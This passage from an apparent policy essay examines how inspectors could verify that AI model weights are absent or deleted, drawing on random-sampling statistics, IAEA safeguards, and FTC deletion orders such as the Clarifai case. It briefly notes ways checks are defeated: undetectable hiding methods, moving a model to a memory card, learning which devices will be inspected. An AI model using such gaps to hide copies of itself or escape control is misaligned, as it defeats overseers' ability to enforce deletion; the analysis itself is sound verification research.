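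Aumann and Lindell also require that their protocol accuse a party only if it cheated. A disk inspection can't meet this standard, because an unreadable area may be a forgotten backup rather than a hidden model. If a cheater can always give an innocent explanation, other parties will hesitate to impose the penalty, which weakens the deterrent.

### What 300 clean checks show

Suppose an agreement covers a million devices, and inspectors pick 300 at random and find no model on any of them. If 1% of all the devices held a model, the chance of 300 clean results would be

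0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

The inspectors can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the devices hold a model, but among a million devices that could still be nearly 10,000. The table uses the same sampling formula as the erasure challenges, adjusted in the last column because inspectors don't check a device twice.

| Devices that hold a model, out of a million | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
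|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 26% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 29,500 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 259,000 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 950,000 |

To have a good chance of finding a single hidden copy, inspectors have to examine nearly every device. Even if they picked 300 new devices at random every month for ten years, they would have only about a 3.5% chance of finding it.

These figures assume that an inspection always finds a model if the device holds one. If it finds only half of them, 300 clean checks limit the share to about 2%, or 20,000 devices. If the violators all use a hiding method the inspection can't detect, the sample provides no limit. The figures also assume that the prover doesn't learn which devices the inspectors have picked in time to move a model off them.

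Random checks therefore suit an agreement meant to keep violations rare or unprofitable, but they are nearly useless to responders who need to find the last copy of a dangerous AI.

### How nuclear inspectors report absence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long experience of reporting that it found no violation. Its inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Before 1991, they concentrated on the material that governments had declared. The discovery that year of a secret weapons programme in Iraq showed how much this approach could miss. In 1997, the agency's board approved a model *Additional Protocol*, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

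The conclusions in the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) vary with what inspectors could check. In the table below, a comprehensive agreement is one that covers all the nuclear material in a country.

| Situation in 2023 | Countries | The IAEA's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 74 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
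| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation unfinished | 62 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 45 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without the comprehensive agreement it requires | 4 | None |

For the 74 countries in the first row, the agency reports that it found "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities" and no sign that anyone had diverted declared material. It concludes that all the material remained in peaceful use, which is its judgement of what the search results mean. A verifier of computers could likewise report "no indication of a model", which claims less than "this company has no model" and is easier to defend.

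The IAEA compares a country's declarations and accounts with the agency's own inspections, satellite images, environmental samples, public sources and third-party information, so its judgement doesn't depend on any single measurement. It must also address every inconsistency it finds. The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* adds that the agency must have done enough inspection work in the country before it draws any conclusion. The agency considers itself unable to give credible assurance that a country without an Additional Protocol has no undeclared material.

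The broader conclusion, about all material, is hard to get, and nearly half of the countries that accept the strongest inspections still lack it. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA reached it for 75 countries in 2025 and was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements.

In the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, IAEA inspectors check only declared material in selected facilities. The IAEA's experience is therefore a limited precedent for an AI treaty between these two countries.

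### When inspectors lose track

The IAEA can also decline to draw a conclusion, as it did recently with some of Iran's nuclear material. Inspectors lost access to several Iranian sites after Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. Going so long without oversight means losing track of the material, which the agency calls losing *continuity of knowledge* (Al-Monitor, 2026). This is equivalent to a break in custody.

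In a letter in January, the IAEA warned Iran that without declarations and access, the agency would be unable to conclude that nobody had diverted the nuclear material (IAEA, 2026). The agency drew no conclusion for 2025 about the material it couldn't verify, which included 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to a statement to its board published by the UK government (2026).

The International Atomic Energy Agency calls its lack of access to Iran's uranium a compliance issue, because Iran had a legal duty to provide access, but doesn't treat it as proof that anyone diverted the uranium. Computer inspectors could likewise report one of three results: evidence of a model, no indication of a model, or no conclusion. If they can report only "pass" or "fail", they have to either clear an encrypted disk they can't read or accuse its owner of hiding something.

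### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Inspectors can track nuclear material by bookkeeping. If somebody removes 10 kg of uranium from a 100 kg store, an inspector can find the loss by weighing what is left. But copying a model leaves the original in place with the same size and hash, so no inspection of the original can show that a copy exists.

A break in custody is worse for a model than for nuclear material because a model can be copied. If inspectors get back to Iran's 440 kg of enriched uranium and find all of it, they will know that none of it went elsewhere. But if they lose sight of a drive for an hour, they can't rule out that someone copied the model, even if it is still there. The seals and cameras used to protect a nuclear store are therefore useful for a drive only if they have worked without interruption since the model was made.

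Nuclear material can also be detected physically, because it emits radiation and handling it can leave particles behind. The IAEA found uranium particles produced by human activity at a place in Iran that the government had never declared as a nuclear site. Stored weights emit no radiation, and a chip holds them with the same kind of electrical charges that hold a photograph. Sampling a room after a drive has been removed would not help an inspector.

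The IAEA can also use a fairly stable threshold, the *significant quantity*, which is the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. The laws of physics determine how much material a bomb needs, though better designs can reduce the amount somewhat. No known law determines how large an AI model must be to have a given ability, and the size needed has been falling quickly.

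The nuclear comparison works better for AI chips, which can't be copied the way files can. The nuclear system is still a useful example of how to word a certificate and what to do when inspectors lose access, but it is much less help in finding copies of a file.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has ordered companies to delete models built with improperly obtained data, a remedy lawyers call *algorithmic disgorgement*. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had illegally collected Facebook users' data. In 2021, the FTC gave the photo app company Everalbum ninety days to delete any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" improperly obtained data.

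This wording defines a banned model by its origin, so it may avoid the question of how similar two sets of weights must be to count as copies. A model distilled from a banned one could fall under the order even though the two share no weights. But a scan can't show what data a model was trained on. The FTC would need training records and witnesses, and the company controls most of those.

A 2026 case shows how little outside evidence there may be for a deletion. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* reports that after the FTC settled with OkCupid, Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, including 3 million photos. On 16 April, it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the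 data. The company didn't answer questions about how many models there had been or how long it had used them.

The public evidence that the models are gone is Clarifai's own statement. It may well be true, since the company had little obvious reason to keep models built on photos from 2014 and would risk its reputation by lying. But nobody outside the company can check the deletions against a list of models, and backups and derived versions may have accumulated over twelve years.

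The FTC settled with OkCupid and its owner, Match, and hadn't accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The settlement also shows how the FTC normally checks that a company obeys an order. According to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*, the companies must submit a sworn acknowledgement of the order within ten days and a detailed compliance report after a year. For ten years they must also create specified records and keep each for five years. The order concerns promises about privacy, not the deletion of models, but similar documents would be weak evidence of deletion because a copied file need not appear in any of them.

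This approach assumes that the company is a covert adversary. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, and a former employee may report it. These risks will deter many companies, but they don't help if an employee has kept a private copy of the model that the managers don't know about.

The FTC may also order fewer deletions in future. In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", according to *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026). He added that all options remain available but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem", Law360 reports. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government also told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change any that unduly burden AI innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach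 To AI Regulation*.

The IAEA also goes beyond its findings when it concludes that nuclear material remained in peaceful use, but it bases that conclusion on inspections and limits it to the material it could evaluate. In the Clarifai case, the public has only the company's statement that the models no longer exist.

### What a strict rule would cost in privacy

A verifier can stop people from using encryption to hide a model by treating all unreadable data as a violation, but this would mostly penalize honest people. Suppose that ten of a million computers hold a hidden model, and that 2% of the other owners have data on their disks that they cannot open and cannot risk overwriting. About 20,000 honest owners would then fail the inspection, or 2,000 for every hidden model. The inspection would catch the ten people hiding a model only if they left it on the computer, and any of them could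 pass by first moving it to a memory card.

The check also harms owners who pass it, because they have to unlock everything. A doctor's computer holds patients' records, a lawyer's holds confidential advice, and a journalist's may identify sources who would be in danger if a government learned their names. A scanner that outputs only "found" or "not found" would reduce this harm if owners could be sure it kept nothing else. It wouldn't help owners who can't unlock everything because they have forgotten a password.

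The rule would also reverse the burden of proof. British law on handing over keys requires reasonable grounds to believe that the person has the key, whereas a strict rule would punish people for data that nobody can open. Some people would probably stop encrypting their disks to avoid trouble, and anyone who stole their laptops could then read their files more easily.

The more a verifier wants to claim, the more privacy it has to invade. To show that fewer than 1% of a million computers hold a model, inspectors need to search 300 of them. To have a 95% chance of finding a single copy, they would need to search 950,000, and the copy could still be on a memory card in somebody's pocket. A free country seems unlikely to accept that much intrusion into personal computers for such a weak assurance.

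A strict rule is easier to justify in a data centre whose owner has agreed to inspections, or on a hospital workstation that staff can wipe without losing anything. It would still cause problems for cloud companies, which often can't decrypt their customers' files. They could put those files on separate machines with no AI chips, and the verifier could record "no conclusion" for those machines without accusing anyone.
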